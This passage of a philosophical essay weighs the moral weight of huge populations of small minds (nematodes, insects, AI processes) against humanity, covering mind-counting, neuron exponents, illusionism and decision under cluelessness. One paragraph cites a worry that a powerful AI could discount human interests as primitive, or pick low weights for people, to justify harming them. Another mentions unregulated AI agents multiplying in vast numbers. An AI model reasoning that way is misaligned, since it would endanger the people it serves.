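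Beckmann and Butlin reply that the passes share much more than a transcript. As the model processes each token, it stores information that later passes look up. In Llama 3 70B, which is at least 20 times smaller than the leading models, the pass after the hundredth token draws on 64,000 such links to earlier passes. These links are a good reason to treat a conversation as one connected process. But Birch could answer that the model can rebuild all the stored information from the transcript, so the transcript and the model already determine everything the links contain.

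Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas, the characters that a model adopts. If a persona is a single mind wherever it appears, the company's million conversations might contain only a few minds. If each persona in each conversation is a separate mind, there could be more than a million.

They also allow that there may be no single correct answer, and cite Jones and colleagues, who argue that people can count language models at different levels for different purposes. That may work for assigning responsibility, but not for adding up welfare, because counting both a conversation and its forward passes would count the same computation twice.

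Even the number of minds on one group of chips is unclear. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, points out that chips usually interweave the calculations for many replies. If each reply would involve a conscious mind when run separately, the interwoven replies might involve many minds or at most one. Shiller finds both answers coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them. In the example, this choice alone changes the count from a million to 10,000 or fewer.

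### Whether identical copies add up

Two computers that run the same program on the same inputs go through the same states. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether this produces two experiences or one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and argues for Duplication.

Unification implies that copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so there is no objection to making the copy. Torturing a person would also add no suffering if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. Bostrom notes that the universe may be infinite, in which case every possible brain state probably exists somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause new pain or pleasure.

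The argument from an infinite universe is weaker than it looks, because infinity is also a problem for Duplication. If the universe already contains infinitely many pains, one more leaves the total unchanged. The argument from copying a brain in pain doesn't have this problem.

Duplication matters most for simple processes. A program whose whole state fits in 20 bits of memory has about a million possible states, so a quadrillion copies can be in at most about a million different states at any moment. Under Unification, the other copies add nothing. For 8.1 quadrillion copies to all be in different states, each needs at least 53 bits of memory.

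Bostrom then asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program.

1. Current flows along the wires, and there is one stream of experience.
2. Someone imagines a plane that divides each wire lengthwise. No current crosses the plane.
3. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into the plane, and does the same in every memory cell and logic gate.
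4. Someone pulls the halves apart, leaving two computers that run the same program.

Imagining a plane that divides a computer's wires into upper and lower halves can't create a second mind, and moving the halves apart shouldn't either if they already work independently. Bostrom concludes that the second stream of experience begins when insulation is inserted between the halves. Until then, current could flow around a blockage in the upper half of a wire through the lower half, but the insulation prevents this. The actual currents are the same in both cases, so the number of minds depends partly on what would happen if a wire were blocked. Adding insulation could therefore double the number of minds without adding any copper or changing the program.

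There are two ways to insert the insulation gradually. If it goes in one component at a time, the machine at some point contains a separate stretch of circuit large enough to support an experience by itself, and that part of the experience exists twice. The other way is to start with a sheet so thin that signals often cross it and thicken it everywhere at once. Bostrom finds it implausible that a second mind appears suddenly at some exact thickness. He suggests that the number of minds rises smoothly from one to two, and might at some point be 1.78.

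Unreliable components lead to the same idea. Suppose every logic gate in a machine sometimes gives the wrong output, but on one run they all happen to be right. If the gates are almost perfectly reliable, the machine runs the program, but if their outputs are random, it only appears to. Bostrom thinks that a machine between these extremes may contain a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85. A pain in such a machine would feel no weaker, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

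One could instead say that the number of minds in such cases is indeterminate. Bostrom replies that fractions could make the concept of a mind more precise. A total can easily include fractions, and ordinary chips are so reliable that the correction would be tiny. But someone who finds 0.85 of a mind absurd may take it as evidence that minds cannot be counted and added in this way.

### Simple learning agents

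In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) concludes that even the reinforcement-learning programs of that time, which were much simpler than language models, deserved a very small amount of moral concern. Such a program receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to get more. He argues that sentience comes in degrees and that these programs carry out, in simplified form, a welfare-relevant operation that animal brains also perform.

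The evidence is strongest for the resemblance to brains. Many of these programs learn from a prediction error:

prediction error = reward + γ × value expected from the new state − value expected from the old state

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Bursts of dopamine in the midbrain closely follow the same formula. But Tomasik points out that dopamine is not pleasure. Pleasure seems to come from the reward itself, and learning involves partly different areas of the brain. So the resemblance is closest for learning, which may not be what matters morally.

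Tomasik guesses that each step of learning matters thousands of times more in a fruit fly, which has 100,000 neurons, than in a program, though he says he made up this ratio. A computer can run thousands of learning steps in the time a fly takes for one, so by this estimate the programs on a graduate student's laptop matter about as much as one insect. There were far fewer such laptops than insects, so he thought insects were a vastly greater concern.

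He expects large totals only later, as computers get faster and companies use learning agents in industry, robots and video games. The total could also be larger if we count programs that pursue goals without learning. Route planners, database tools and translation software would then have some tiny weight, and perhaps so would a protein that folds to minimise its energy.

Counting such simple systems also raises humanity's total. Tomasik accepts that parts of our brains may be as complex as these programs and may be conscious to themselves, although we don't notice it. A human brain has enough neurons for 860,000 groups the size of a fly's brain. If each group counted for one-millionth of a person, they would add 0.86 to each person's weight, and it would take almost twice as many AI processes to match humanity.

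It is also hard to tell whether a learning agent's welfare is positive or negative. One program learns to balance a pole and receives a reward of 0 while the pole stands and −1 when it falls. If the program runs for a fixed time, adding 2 to every reward makes all of them positive without changing which actions are best. If the sign of the reward determined whether the program suffered, a programmer could turn an enormous total of suffering into happiness by editing one number, without changing any program's behavior. Tomasik rejects this view and suggests that suffering involves trying to avoid something and pleasure involves seeking it. But he admits that the pole balancer could be seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a falling one.

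### How many processes would match humanity

If each AI process has an expected weight one-millionth that of a person, 8.1 × 10^15 processes, or a million per person, would have to run at once to match 8.1 billion people. If everyone alive were talking to a chatbot at once, those conversations would weigh as much as 8,100 people.

Hardware limits how many processes can run. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates that the AI chips produced in 2025 alone can perform 1.3 × 10^22 operations per second. He takes 10^15 operations per second as a rough equivalent of a human brain, following an estimate by Joe Carlsmith. For a language model, he uses Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, producing 100 tokens per second.

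The table uses these figures and scales the human estimate down by neuron count to get estimates for a fruit fly and a nematode. It assumes that all the chips run at full speed and do nothing else.

| Subject | Operations per second for each | Most that could run at once | Total if each has a weight of one in a million | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | 2.6 × 10^15 | 5 million | 5 people | 1,620 |
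| Conversation with Llama-2 7B | 1.4 × 10^12 | 9.3 billion | 9,300 people | 0.87 |
| Process the size of a fly's brain | 1.2 × 10^9 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 11 million people | 1 in 1,400 |
| Process the size of a nematode's | 3.5 × 10^6 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 3.7 billion people | 1 in 460,000 |

None of these totals reaches 8.1 billion people. For conversations to reach it, each would have to count for almost as much as a person. Processes the size of a nematode's nervous system come closest. A little over twice the hardware would be enough for them, but only if each had a weight of one in a million. If weight were proportional to neuron count, each would have a weight of 1 in 285 million. Processes the size of a fly's brain would need about 725 times the hardware, which the world has between 2035 and 2040 in Shiller's moderate scenario.

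Treating each forward pass as a subject, instead of each conversation, gives many more subjects with much shorter lives, and the total experience per hour stays the same. The same chips could start about 930 billion passes per second with Llama-2 7B, or 8.1 × 10^15 in under two and a half hours. But each conversation produces its tokens one after another, so there are never more passes in progress than conversations. As with births among small animals, the number of passes matters only if something counts once per individual.

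Shiller's own forecasts count what he calls digital minds, which he identifies by outward traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence. He leaves open whether they feel anything. One forecast starts from what people might use such systems for, and gives a median of 1.3 billion in 2050. For them to matter as much in total as today's human population, each would have to matter six times as much as a person. The other forecast starts from hardware and assumes that digital minds use only a small share of it. Its optimistic version gives 284 billion in 2050, each of which would have to matter 1/35 as much as a person.

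Not all of these minds would be active at once. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend runs for about six hours a week, so out of a billion, about 36 million would be running at any moment. The mean of his use-based forecast for 2050 is 12 billion, nine times the median, because it includes unlikely scenarios with huge numbers of artificial workers or simulated people. In an expected-value calculation, most of the total would therefore come from scenarios that probably won't happen.

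These forecasts leave out most of the simple programs Tomasik has in mind, since few of those programs have noticeable goals or personalities. The forecasts are more useful for questions about person-like AI than for the argument about vast numbers of minimal minds.

### Copies that anyone can make

Unlike the number of nematodes, the number of AI processes is a human choice. A current AI chip uses about 700 watts and can carry out some 3.5 × 10^15 operations per second. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, a million processes the size of a fly's brain would use about $400 worth of electricity in a year. If each process has one-millionth the moral weight of a person, that $400 would add the equivalent of one person for a year, excluding the price of the chips. At the same weight per process, a million processes the size of a nematode's brain would cost about $1.20.

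The figures Grilo used for GiveWell's charities imply that saving a year of human life costs about $64. Simply adding up welfare would therefore favour running tiny happy programs over saving lives if the smaller processes had this weight, but not if only the larger ones did.

Because AI processes are easy to copy, the total is also easy to manipulate. Unlike the stranger in Pascal's mugging, someone with a data centre could create an enormous population and then ask others to give its interests priority. One could ignore processes that someone created to raise the total, but this is hard to reconcile with the idea that suffering matters wherever it occurs, because if a program can suffer, its owner's motive for running it does not make the suffering less real.

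A population may also grow without anyone choosing its size. Shiller notes that without regulation, some free agents (AI systems that pursue their own goals without a fixed role) might reproduce in very large numbers. His forecasts leave out this possibility. He expects that most digital minds will serve human needs, and that people will run vast numbers of them only if small numbers aren't enough or the extra cost is negligible.

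### Many small minds or a few large ones

Hardware owners can also choose the size of each process. The same chips could run many tiny minds or a few enormous ones, and Sebo expects the most welfare in these two kinds of population. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss possible digital lives free of pain and disease and full of happiness. Shiller cites their work for the possibility that such minds have a very different scale of welfare from ours, in which case we could learn little about how much is at stake by counting them.

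The neuron exponent b shows when each of these would have the larger total. Let C be the capacity of all the chips, H the capacity of a human brain and s the capacity that each process uses. There are C ÷ s processes, and if capacity takes the place of neurons, each has a weight of (s ÷ H)^b. Multiplying these gives:

total in human equivalents = (C ÷ H) × (H ÷ s)^(1 − b)

When b = 1, the size of the processes does not affect the total. When b is below 1, the hardware produces a larger total by running many small processes than by running a few big ones, and when b is above 1, the reverse is true. The table applies the formula to the 2025 chips and assumes that every process is certainly sentient.

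| How the hardware is divided | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes the size of a nematode's nervous system | 27 times humanity's total | 1/620 | 1/10,500,000 |
| Processes the size of a fly's brain | 1.5 times | 1/620 | 1/580,000 |
| Processes the size of a human brain | 1/620 | 1/620 | 1/620 |
| One process that uses everything | 1/2,200,000 | 1/620 | 5.8 times |

Nematodes do not outweigh humanity if the exponent is above 1.27, but above 1.39 a single mind using all the 2025 chips would. With the computing capacity in Shiller's moderate scenario for 2030, the second threshold falls to 1.13, so any exponent high enough to keep nematodes from outweighing humanity would let a single mind using all that capacity outweigh it instead.

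## Weights that are chosen, not discovered

The calculations so far treat the weight of an ant, a worm or a computer process as an unknown number that better evidence might reveal. Some philosophers doubt that such a number always exists. If they are right, people partly choose the weights, and anyone who dislikes the idea that nematodes outweigh humanity might ask why we shouldn't choose lower ones.

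### Illusionism and eliminativism

Illusionism is the view that experience has no private, inner qualities beyond what brains do, and only seems to have them. An illusionist agrees that a person with a burnt hand pulls it away, complains and remembers the burn for years, but denies that the pain also has a raw feel that a complete account of the person's brain would leave out.

Luke Muehlhauser explains the idea with the eye's blind spot in his *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* for Open Philanthropy. The eye has no light-sensitive cells where the optic nerve leaves it, yet people seem to see a continuous scene. Scientists have to explain only why the scene seems continuous, not how it really could be. Muehlhauser thinks the same is true of some features that experience seems to have, such as inner qualities that no account of the brain's workings could capture. He still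 thinks people are conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be a person. He doubts that there is anything it is like to be a chess computer, and considers this difference morally important.

Eliminativists would rather stop using the word "conscious" altogether. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014), Tomasik wants to describe minds in more specific terms, as biologists now do with living things instead of explaining life by a vital force. He suggests picturing a human and an insect as a professional race car and a child's toy car, which share some features but differ greatly in size, complexity and ability.

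On this view, "Do insects feel pain?" has no yes-or-no answer. An insect's recoiling, learning and internal processing are part of what we mean by pain, not evidence of some further event behind them. Tomasik still thinks we can be uncertain about the facts, because much of what matters in suffering happens deep inside the brain, where it is hard to inspect. A researcher who knew everything about an ant's behaviour could still be unsure what its brain is doing.

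### Cases the facts may not settle

The philosopher François Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, distinguishes a strong and a weak illusionism. Strong illusionists say that felt experience doesn't exist. Weak illusionists say that it exists and is a physical process, but one quite unlike what people seem to find when they look inward. Kammerer thinks that one of these must be right if the mind is entirely physical, and he argues that the weak version leaves some questions about other species without an answer:

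1. Our inward picture of experience doesn't exactly fit anything in the brain.
2. The word "experience" must therefore refer to whatever process in us comes closest to the picture. Scientists might find, for example, that this is a way of broadcasting information across the brain.
3. Other species have processes that resemble ours in some respects and differ in others.
4. Nothing determines how close the resemblance has to be, and other animals very probably have no inward picture of their own that we could consult.
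5. In some cases, people can therefore only decide whether to use the word.

The nerve ring of *C. elegans* does something like broadcasting when it combines signals from several senses. If Kammerer is right, we might not be able to settle whether that is close enough to count as experience, even with complete maps of the worm's nervous system and ours.

His argument does not work against someone who thinks experience is something beyond the physical. On that view, there is always a fact about whether a worm feels anything, even if nobody can ever learn it. Muehlhauser assumes illusionism, which he says seems to be uncommon among researchers, and he is only moderately confident that consciousness has fuzzy boundaries.

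If sentience has fuzzy boundaries, it is less clear what a probability of sentience measures. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that wondering whether all mammals are probably conscious begins to look like wondering whether any birds are wise. Muehlhauser quotes this approvingly, but still gives probabilities because nobody has yet broken consciousness down into better-defined parts.

Suppose someone gives nematodes a 1 percent chance of being sentient. Some of her doubt may be about how the worm's neurons work, and some about whether she would call their activity feeling if she understood it. The second kind of doubt is more like doubt about values than about facts, so the two-envelopes problem may arise again.

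### What ethics could rest on instead

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if nothing is conscious in the relevant sense but some things have moral status, consciousness can't be necessary for moral status. Strong illusionism also affects their insect argument, which weights each being by its capacity for conscious pleasure and pain. If nobody has that capacity, the totals for humanity and the insects are both zero, so an illusionist has to restate the premise in terms of something that exists.

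Kammerer argues that illusionists can't simply replace felt experience with the brain process that people mistake for it. People are sure pain is bad because its badness seems obvious when they attend to their own pain. But if looking inward misleads us about what pain is, it may also mislead us about its value. He compares this to discovering that "God" is really the whole of nature, or aliens running a simulation. People would then lose their reason for obeying God's will, which was that God is perfectly good.

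This argument weakens the usual reason for caring about pain but doesn't show that pain is harmless. Kammerer thinks most of what people value can still have value on another basis, and he suggests desires as that basis. An animal in pain normally wants it to stop, and researchers can study what animals want without knowing how anything feels to them.

Replacing experience with desire doesn't remove small systems from the sum. Kammerer advises against looking for another property that sharply divides creatures that matter from those that don't. He describes a scale from basic valuing, which on some views even bacteria can do, to human caring, in which a person also wants to keep wanting something. He says that caring matters more but doesn't say how much more, so bacteria could still outweigh humanity if basic valuing gave each of them more than the break-even weight.

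### A measure that people decide upon

Tomasik goes further than Kammerer. In his Reducing Suffering essay on brain size, he says we choose how to measure conscious emotion, based on which features of minds we find morally compelling. Scientists can measure how fast neurons fire, but no fact about the brain determines how to convert those rates into an amount of suffering. He thinks nothing requires us to give bigger brains more weight, just as nothing requires us to begin the alphabet with A instead of P.

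He also thinks equal weights are appealing largely because of a mistaken view of consciousness. If consciousness were an extra property that a brain either has or lacks, it would be natural to suppose that all conscious brains have it equally. He instead thinks of consciousness as many kinds of computation, and on that view, treating all conscious minds alike seems to him almost obviously untenable. The question left for him is whether brain size matters a little or a lot.

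Tomasik's own views changed in this way. In his 2009 post, he wrote that consciousness felt like a binary state, present when he was awake and absent under general anaesthesia. He added that this proved little, since his brain had been the same size throughout his adult life. By 2012 he had come to believe that consciousness is nothing over and above physical processes, but he was still drawn to counting each unified mind equally. He wrote that dividing one mind into two might double its moral weight, since consciousness, unlike mass and energy, is not subject to a conservation law.

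His diagnosis removes one reason for equal weights but doesn't refute them, because someone can understand all the computations and still choose to care equally about every unified mind. If weights are measured relative to a human's, nematodes dominate unless one's credence in equal weights is tiny, and a plausible story about why people find equality attractive can hardly lower anyone's credence that far.

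Muehlhauser's report also gives a care-based account, in which whether and how much a system counts depends partly on what we decide to care about. When he asks whether a fish matters morally, he means whether it has properties he would care about if he knew more and had more time to think. If the fish isn't conscious, he isn't sure he cares whether it gets what it wants, any more than he cares whether a chess program wins.

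He nevertheless refused to define consciousness as whatever processes he morally cares about, because this would confuse explanation with moral judgement. He concluded that mammals, birds and fish are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be, though he called his probabilities "made-up". He left moral weight for later, so he didn't assess whether insects could outweigh people by their numbers.

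### Choosing low weights to avoid the conclusion

If weights express what people care about, then a person's reaction to a total is evidence about her weights. Someone who has thought carefully about all the nematodes in the soil and still cares more about humanity has learned that she gives each worm less than its break-even weight. The philosopher David DeGrazia, quoted in Reducing Suffering, reasons similarly. He says that our duties to insects would be enormous if insects were sentient and all sentient beings had equal status. Most people don't think we need to worry much about whether insects are sentient, and he takes this to suggest that insects would have a lower status than ours even if they were sentient.

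Tomasik also based his neuron exponent of 2/5 on a feeling about one cockroach. It is hard to see why a feeling about all nematodes couldn't be used to set it.

The two feelings give very different exponents, which imply different weights for other animals. The table shows what follows from several starting judgements if weight depends only on a power of neuron count.

| Starting judgement | Neuron exponent | Cockroaches that equal one person | Chickens that equal one person | Soil nematodes' total, relative to humanity |
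|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person matters as much as 100 cockroaches | 0.4 | 100 | 11 | 23 million times |
| Weight is proportional to neurons | 1 | 100,000 | 390 | 190 times |
| Soil nematodes equal humanity | 1.27 | 2.2 million | 2,000 | equal |
| Soil nematodes count for a thousandth of humanity | 1.62 | 130 million | 16,000 | 1/1,000 |

Someone who starts from the last judgement must accept that one person outweighs 16,000 chickens in equal distress, whatever she thinks of chickens. She could drop the formula and set a weight for each kind of animal separately, but then she would have to explain why the weights fall so steeply just where the animals become numerous.

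Choosing weights to fit a total one already wants is also arbitrary, because anyone could use the same method to reach the total they want. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whom Tomasik also quotes, worry that a powerful AI might notice that people excuse killing insects partly because insect brains are primitive, and conclude that it is allowed to kill people because their brains are primitive compared with its own. An AI that wanted human interests to count for little could use the method in the table's last row to give us low weights.

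Self-interest can also affect the answer. Tomasik says that having to worry about small brains makes life much harder, so we should be somewhat suspicious of views that give them little weight. Appearance affects our judgement as well. Insects seem more real to us when we look at them closely, although viewing distance has no moral importance. Muehlhauser describes a video of a crab tearing off its own claw. The crab looked nonchalant, so his first intuition was that it couldn't be conscious, but he adds that a crab in agony may look like that.

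Finally, people have little feeling for such large numbers. Few would react differently to 10^17 worms than to 10^20, a thousand times as many, so their reactions can't show whether a worm's weight is 1 in 50 million or 1 in 50 billion. But intuitions about single animals have the same weakness. Someone who feels that a worm matters "a tiny bit" can't tell by introspection whether she means a billionth or a trillionth, and whether soil nematodes outweigh humanity depends on the difference.

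This makes it unreasonable to let one intuition, about a single animal or about a total, set the weights. Muehlhauser's method is harder to call arbitrary, because he tries to predict what he would value if he were better informed, and he tests his judgements on many cases. These include an injury he doesn't notice at first and a short program that only increases a variable called "my_pain". Someone using this method can count her dislike of the nematodes' total as one judgement among many, as long as she expects it to survive further learning and reflection.

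### What a consistent set of weights requires

One way to keep nematodes from outweighing humanity is to let each worm's weight fall as the number of worms rises. Suppose someone decides that all soil nematodes together will always count for a tenth as much as humanity. Each worm then counts for one 540-billionth as much as one human. If half the worms died, each survivor's weight would double, so the loss of 2.2 × 10^20 animals would leave the total unchanged. One worm's importance would depend on how many worms live on other continents, much as it does on the view that extra lives have diminishing value.

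The result would also depend on how one groups the animals. If each group can count for at most a thousandth as much as humanity and all insects form one group, they can never come close to outweighing us. But there are at least a million insect species, and if each is a separate group, insects together could count for a thousand times as much as humanity.

Another way is to choose a weight that stays the same however many animals there are. At a weight of 1 in 100 billion, soil nematodes together count for just over half as much as humanity. Adding marine nematodes raises the total to about 1.2 times humanity's, so this weight is too high to keep humanity ahead. The combined total for all kinds of small system also has to stay below humanity's, because ten kinds that each count for nine-tenths as much as humanity would together count for nine times as much.

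The weight also has to work for populations that don't exist yet. If ten billion other planets each had as many nematodes as the Earth, while the number of humans stayed the same, each worm's weight would have to be below 1 in 5.4 × 10^20 for humanity to outweigh them. At that weight, all the soil nematodes alive today would count for less than one person. Someone who insists that nematodes must never outweigh humanity, however many there are, has to accept a weight this low now because of populations that may never exist. If there is no limit to how many nematodes there could be, no fixed weight above zero is low enough.

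This problem extends beyond animals. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016), notes of a discussion with Muehlhauser, Tomasik holds that everything, even an electron, fits the concept of consciousness to some degree. The universe has roughly 10^80 electrons, so they would outweigh humanity if each had more than 1 part in 1.2 × 10^70 of a human's moral weight. Tomasik doesn't estimate an electron's weight, but he thinks the combined weight of all electrons might be morally relevant.

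A sharp cut-off would avoid all this by setting weights below some level to zero. Suppose the cut-off is one-millionth of a person's weight and weight is proportional to neuron count, which puts the line at 86,000 neurons. Crossing the line changes one animal's weight by only a millionth of a person's, but it changes the combined weight of 10^19 animals by about 1,200 times humanity's total. A person who chooses this cut-off only because it keeps the total small has no argument against setting it slightly lower.

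Muehlhauser has a reason for giving some systems zero weight that doesn't depend on what the total would be. He thinks a system has weight only if it has certain features that interact in the right way. For example, he wouldn't care about a machine that imitated a human brain by looking up its responses in a gigantic table, even if it performed more computing steps than the brain does. He doesn't yet know whether insects have the right features, because he doesn't understand well enough how their brains work. His rule might include or exclude nematodes, and no one can tell in advance whether its answer will be convenient.

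We also risk discounting the same animal twice. Kagan would measure an animal's suffering first and then discount it for the animal's lower moral status. Tomasik thinks these steps blur together, since saying that a human suffers more than a raccoon partly means that we care more about the human. If a nematode's weight of 1 in 285 million already reflects how much someone cares about it, multiplying that weight by a thousandth for low status counts the same attitude twice.

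### Realists and care-based thinkers

A realist thinks there is a fact about how much a worm feels. She may find the nematodes' total unwelcome, but her dislike isn't evidence about a worm's nervous system, so she can't lower the worm's weight merely because the total is too large. She can still take the total as a reason to doubt that welfare can be added across individuals.

A care-based thinker partly decides the total. But because she applies what she cares about consistently, the facts can still lead her to conclusions she didn't want. Muehlhauser began his investigation hoping to find good reasons to draw a line among animals, perhaps between those with a cortex and those without. He found no compelling reason for any line stricter than having a nervous system. Partly as a result, Open Philanthropy began looking into grants for fish welfare, although he warned that later work on moral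 weight could undermine the case for them.

In their conversation, Muehlhauser and Tomasik agree that consciousness is physical, has no sharp boundary and varies along many dimensions. They disagree about how to treat things that fit the concept very poorly. Muehlhauser compares consciousness to furniture, a concept with fuzzy edges that still excludes electrons entirely. He also says that someone who loves brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to love sea slugs a little just because the two aren't infinitely different. Tomasik replies that such cases matter to anyone who wants to maximise something. An agent that wanted as many tables as possible would have to decide whether an electron counts as a table even slightly, because there are so many electrons.

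They may agree in ordinary cases, since a weight of one trillionth and a weight of zero lead to the same choice about a single worm. Their choices differ only when the numbers are enormous, as in the argument from numbers. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Tomasik also finds it unappealing that suffering in fundamental physics might dominate everything else, and he would to some extent like to limit his concern to animals such as complex vertebrates. He deals with this through something like a moral parliament, instead of lowering the weights until the total looks right.

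Some of their disagreement may still be about facts. If both learned exactly how an insect's brain works, their weights might move closer together. The notes suggest they could also agree on a way to improve their judgements, such as learning many more true things, and see which way their intuitions shift. That would give a little evidence about what each would value on reflection.

If they still disagreed after learning everything relevant, no experiment could show that either was wrong. They would care about different things, and would have to bargain over any money they spent together. Experiments might also fail to settle a disagreement between two realists about a worm's pain, but at least one of the realists would be mistaken.

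## From the larger total to what to do

If weight is proportional to neuron count, soil nematodes outweigh humanity 190 times over. Someone who accepts this weighting, whether she thinks she discovered it or chose it, still has to decide what to do, because the total measures how much is at stake in nematodes' lives, while the value of an act depends on how much welfare it changes.

### A large total and a small effect

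Grilo's figures imply that saving a year of human life costs about $64, so $6,400 would save 100 years. A hypothetical $6,400 soil treatment lasts a year, covers one hectare and raises the welfare of every nematode there by 1 percent of a healthy worm's. About three million nematodes live under an average square metre of land, so the hectare has about 30 billion. At a weight of 1 in 285 million each, they count for about 105 people, so the treatment is worth about one year of human life. Spending the money on people would do roughly 95 times as much good.

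This comparison depends on how many worms the money reaches, how much each one counts and how much its life improves, not on the figure of 190. If half the world's nematodes died, their total would halve, but the treatment would do as much good as before. With a neuron exponent of 0.5 instead of 1, the same hectare of worms would count as much as about 1.8 million people, and the treatment would do nearly 180 times as much good as the money spent on people.

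The total still matters in two ways. A method that works on one hectare could work on billions of others, so a large total means a good method stays useful for a long time. Some acts also affect a large share of a population at once, and Sebo gives climate change as an example. Warmer climates tend to favour smaller animals, so a hotter world might contain more welfare in total but less per animal. He stresses that this is only a possibility. If it happened, and small animals had more expected welfare in total than large ones, a utilitarian would have to judge climate change in that period mainly by its effects on small animals.

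### Sebo's practical limits

Sebo thinks a utilitarian who accepts the larger total may still have reason to put people first for now. One reason is that people know fairly well how to give a human or an elephant a good life, but they don't know how to give an insect one, especially while most insects die soon after hatching. People could easily add insects to the world, but if those insects' lives are bad on the whole, nobody faces the pure form of the choice that Sebo calls rebugnant.

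We are less ignorant about insect farms, where people decide how many insects exist and how they live. In *The catastrophic rise of insect farming*, Vinding argues that animal advocates could have made the industry's growth considerably less likely, or kept it smaller, if large donors had paid for research and campaigns against it.

Sebo's other reason is the far future. What happens to humanity will probably determine how many sentient beings can exist later and how well they live. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and people who left it could fill other planets with happy animals, or build solar-powered computers that run many more happy minds. Helping humanity survive now might therefore do more for small systems in the long run than helping them directly. Climate change could be bad even if it increased the welfare of small animals for a while, because it makes human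 extinction more likely.

This argument defends human survival, but it does much less for ordinary human interests. It gives nobody a reason to prefer a longer holiday to a cheap improvement for insects. It also assumes that people with more power will use it kindly. But Sebo himself says in his interview with Clearer Thinking that people kill more than 100 billion captive land animals a year. If our descendants took insect farms to other planets, the far future would be a reason against putting humans first.

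Sebo calls the arguments from ignorance and indirect effects "plausible but not decisive". As people learn more about small animals, they will be able to help them more, and ignorance will become a weaker excuse. He guesses that utilitarians won't have to give priority to creating insects in the near future, but he thinks they should already count the effects of farming, deforestation and building on insects. He expects a reversal in the long run. In a passage from his 2025 book, quoted by Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, he writes that if people could sustainably devote most of their resources to nonhumans, "we might have a duty to do so".

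Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong wish Sebo had described that world. They offer candidates, including a planet covered in server farms, where humans live modestly as janitors and the machines have a 1 percent chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AI minds. The expected number of AI minds there is about 120 times today's human population, so if each counted for as much as a person, Sebo's reasoning would seem to favour the janitors' planet over ours.

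### Acting when the sign is unknown

Some ways of helping small animals are good whether or not their lives are worth living. For example, an insecticide that kills the same number of insects more quickly spares them pain. But much of what people do to small animals changes how many of them there are, and whether that is good depends on whether their lives are good or bad overall. Grilo, who at first favoured more farmland and later recommended only research, put the chance that nematodes' lives are bad at 58.7 percent.

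Suppose a project gives people 1 unit of benefit and also changes the number of soil animals. The effect on the animals is 40 units, but nobody knows whether it is good or bad. (Grilo's ratio for GiveWell's charities is about this large when weight is proportional to neuron count.) Someone could act on a slight lean:

- If the chance that the effect is good is 53 percent, its expected value is 0.53 × 40 − 0.47 × 40, or 2.4 units. The animals matter more than the people in the decision, and both favour the project.
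- At 51 percent, the expected value is 0.8 units, and the people matter slightly more.
- At 47 percent, it is −2.4 units, and the project is worse than doing nothing.

A single new study of worms could easily move an estimate from 53 to 47 percent. If we act on estimates this close to 50 percent, a health charity can go from being judged worth funding to harmful without any change in what it does for people.

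Research looks better on these figures. At even odds, the project has an expected value of 1 unit, all of it from the benefit to people. If a study could show for certain whether the effect was good or bad, the donor would fund the project when it was good, for 41 units, and drop it when it was bad. That averages 20.5 units, so the study would be worth up to 19.5. A study with a 1 percent chance of finding the answer would be worth about 0.2 units, and Henry Howard, who told Grilo that the question was unanswerable, would put the chance lower.

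The third option is to ignore the animals until someone knows more. People often defend this by saying that for every way the project might help worms, there is a matching way it might harm them, so the expected effect is zero and the known benefit to people should decide the matter. The philosopher James Lenman objected to this kind of reasoning about the remote effects of our acts. He argued that having no reason to think good effects more likely than bad ones is not a reason to think them equally likely.

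Hilary Greaves accepts that such effects cancel in some cases. Helping someone across a road may delay a driver, change which children are born and affect events for centuries, but nothing suggests that helping is more likely to end badly than not helping. She calls this simple cluelessness, and contrasts it with complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

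Nematodes look like a complex case. There are reasons to think their lives are good and reasons to think they are bad, and farmland may or may not reduce their numbers. One test is whether a small bonus would settle the matter. If the odds were exactly even, any benefit to people would make the project worth doing. But if the donor can say only that the chance of a good effect is somewhere between 40 and 60 percent, the expected effect on the animals lies anywhere between −8 and +8 units. A benefit to people of 1 unit, or even 5, would then not settle the matter.

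On this view she has no verdict on the health charity, or on any other act that changes how people use a lot of land. She could avoid this by setting aside the effects she is clueless about and acting on the rest. Sebo allows something like this for microbes, but only if people have no knowledge of microbes' welfare and no power over it. If they have a little of either, the microbes stay in the calculation, where they may or may not change the result. Biologists know what eats nematodes and which soils hold the most of them, but not whether nematodes feel anything. It is hard to say whether that counts as no knowledge or a little, and the donor may ignore the larger part of what her money might do only if it counts as none.

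### Rights, ties and harm

Many people would save a neighbour from a trolley rather than ten million ants without doing any of this arithmetic. They might think that nobody may kill a person to save ants, or that they owe more to a neighbour. What these reasons imply depends on whether the trolley is heading towards the neighbour or the ants, which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's example leaves open. The table keeps the earlier figures, which count the colony as ten people if ants are certainly sentient.

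| Principle | Trolley heading for the ants | Trolley heading for the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Save the larger total | Turn it onto the neighbour | Let it go on |
| Save the larger total, with a 10 percent chance that ants are sentient | Tie | Tie |
| Never kill a person to save others | Let it go on | Turn it onto the ants |
| Never kill a person or an ant to save others | Let it go on | Let it go on |
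| A neighbour counts for more than ten strangers | Let it go on | Turn it onto the ants |

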